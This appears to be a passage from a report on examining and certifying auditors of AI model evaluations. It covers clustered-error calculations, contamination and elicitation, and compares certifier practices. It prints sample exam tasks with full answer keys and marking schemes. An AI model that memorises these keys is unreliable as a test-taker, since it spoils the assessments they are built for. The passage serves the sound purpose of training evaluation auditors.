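> A model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly. The questions come in 20 groups of 10, and answers within a group correlate at 0.1. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 3.43 points. To allow for the groups, multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation. Calculate a 95% interval for the model's accuracy on similar questions. Does it rule out an accuracy of 70%?

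Each step earns one mark:

- The multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9.
- The standard error is 3.43 × √1.9, or 4.7 points.
- The interval is 52.7% to 71.3%.
- The interval includes 70%, so it does not rule out that accuracy.

A candidate who multiplies the standard error instead of the variance by 1.9 gets an interval of 49.2% to 74.8% and loses only one mark, because the later steps are still correct. A candidate who ignores the groups gets 55.3% to 68.7% and concludes that the model is below the threshold. They should get only the mark for the interval, since this is the mistake the task is meant to catch. The examiner can also change the correlation to 0.03, which gives 54.4% to 69.6% and reverses the answer, so that candidates can't rely on a leaked solution.

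The last task calls for judgement and is worth 8 marks.

> A developer claims that its model is below the danger threshold of 70%. After tuning, the model scored 72% on 50 held-out questions. The developer then found 10 of these questions online, removed them, and now reports 67.5% on the other 40. The file does not record when the developer decided to search for leaked questions. In no more than 300 words, say whether this evidence supports the claim and what else you would ask for.

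| What the answer does | Marks |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the evidence does not support the claim, without concluding that the model is dangerous | 2 |
| Explains that the 10 questions may have been easier than the rest, so that removing them could lower the score even if no answers had leaked | 2 |
| Notes that 40 questions leave a wide margin of error (about 53% to 82%, even if they are independent) | 1 |
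| Asks for evidence that could change the conclusion, such as results on new questions of matching difficulty | 2 |
| Asks whether the developer planned the search before it saw the 72% | 1 |

An answer that accepts the developer's claim gets at most three marks, however well the candidate writes.

### What examiners can mark consistently

Two markers should nearly always give the same marks for the recall and calculation tasks. For the judgement task, they would probably agree on how to mark the conclusion but not always on how to mark the requests for more evidence. If a candidate asks for another team to try to improve the prompt, one marker might call this irrelevant to the leaked questions, while another might give full marks because a higher score would settle the matter. The marking guide could award marks for any request that the candidate links to the conclusion, and markers could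 practise on sample answers. Two people should then mark the same answers separately to check whether the guide works.

Most of the certifiers avoid this problem by using multiple choice. PECB says 44 of its 80 questions measure evaluation, the most demanding kind of thinking it tests. But picking out "the removed questions may have been easier" from a list is easier than thinking of it while reading a file. BABL AI uses some short answers and tells candidates what each must contain. For one question about discrimination, for example, they must name the group at risk, the feature of the system responsible and the exact mechanism. These instructions make the answers easier to mark, but they also tell candidates what to look for.

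The same division runs through all four principles.

| | Suits a written exam | Needs supervised practice |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Spotting a topic that the questions miss | Deciding whether the questions cover enough for the claim |
| Elicitation | Explaining held-out items and stopping rules | Finding a better setup; judging whether a team tried hard enough |
| Contamination | Calculating how much leaked questions could change a score | Searching for leaks; reading an agent's logs |
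| Uncertainty | Calculating and interpreting an interval | Choosing a method when the data are sparse |

Of the four principles, uncertainty is the easiest to examine and elicitation is the hardest. An exam writer who wants consistent marks will be tempted to ask mostly about confidence intervals, and could certify auditors who would never ask for a better prompt.

### Knowing the principles but not the system

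A candidate could do well on all three tasks and still be unable to audit a current system. In one case mentioned earlier, a hosting company never passed the reasoning-effort setting on to the model. An auditor who knew the principle of elicitation might see "high" in the settings and check no further, while someone used to reading logs might notice that the model wrote no more than it did on "low".

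Practitioners share this worry. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, says that people who assure AI systems should at least have used and helped to build them. Cari Miller, who runs an AI governance centre, expects the work to be a "team sport" for statisticians, lawyers and sector experts, among others.

Certifiers partly answer the objection by requiring experience. PECB's lead auditors need five years of professional experience, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. But candidates can earn those hours by planning audits, reviewing documents and drafting reports, without ever reading a model's test log. BABL AI says its course does not prepare people to audit algorithms without supervision from a more experienced auditor.

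An examiner could test practical skill more directly by planting known faults in a complete evaluation file from a current tool and asking candidates to find them. The faults might include a setting that had no effect or a dropped prompt that scored above the threshold. Markers could count how many faults each candidate found, which takes less judgement than grading an essay. The exam would have to limit the number of findings or deduct marks for false alarms, because a candidate who listed 40 suspicions might find every fault by luck. The examiner would also need a new file every year or so. Since examiners can plant only faults they already know about, the exam would be a weak test of how a candidate would handle a new kind of fault.

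Supervised practice helps with unfamiliar problems, but few people are qualified to supervise. Brown observes that the firms best placed to assess AI systems technically often lack deep training in assurance, and vice versa. For the first few years, a trainee may need two supervisors, an experienced auditor and someone who runs evaluations.

The objection is a good reason to require more than a written exam before someone can sign audit conclusions, but the exam is still worth keeping because practical experience leaves gaps too. An engineer who runs evaluations every day may still treat 200 related questions as independent and declare the model safe, an error that the calculation task would expose in a few minutes. Passing the written exam could reasonably qualify someone to join an audit team, but to sign the conclusion, they should also have worked on several supervised audits of current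 systems.
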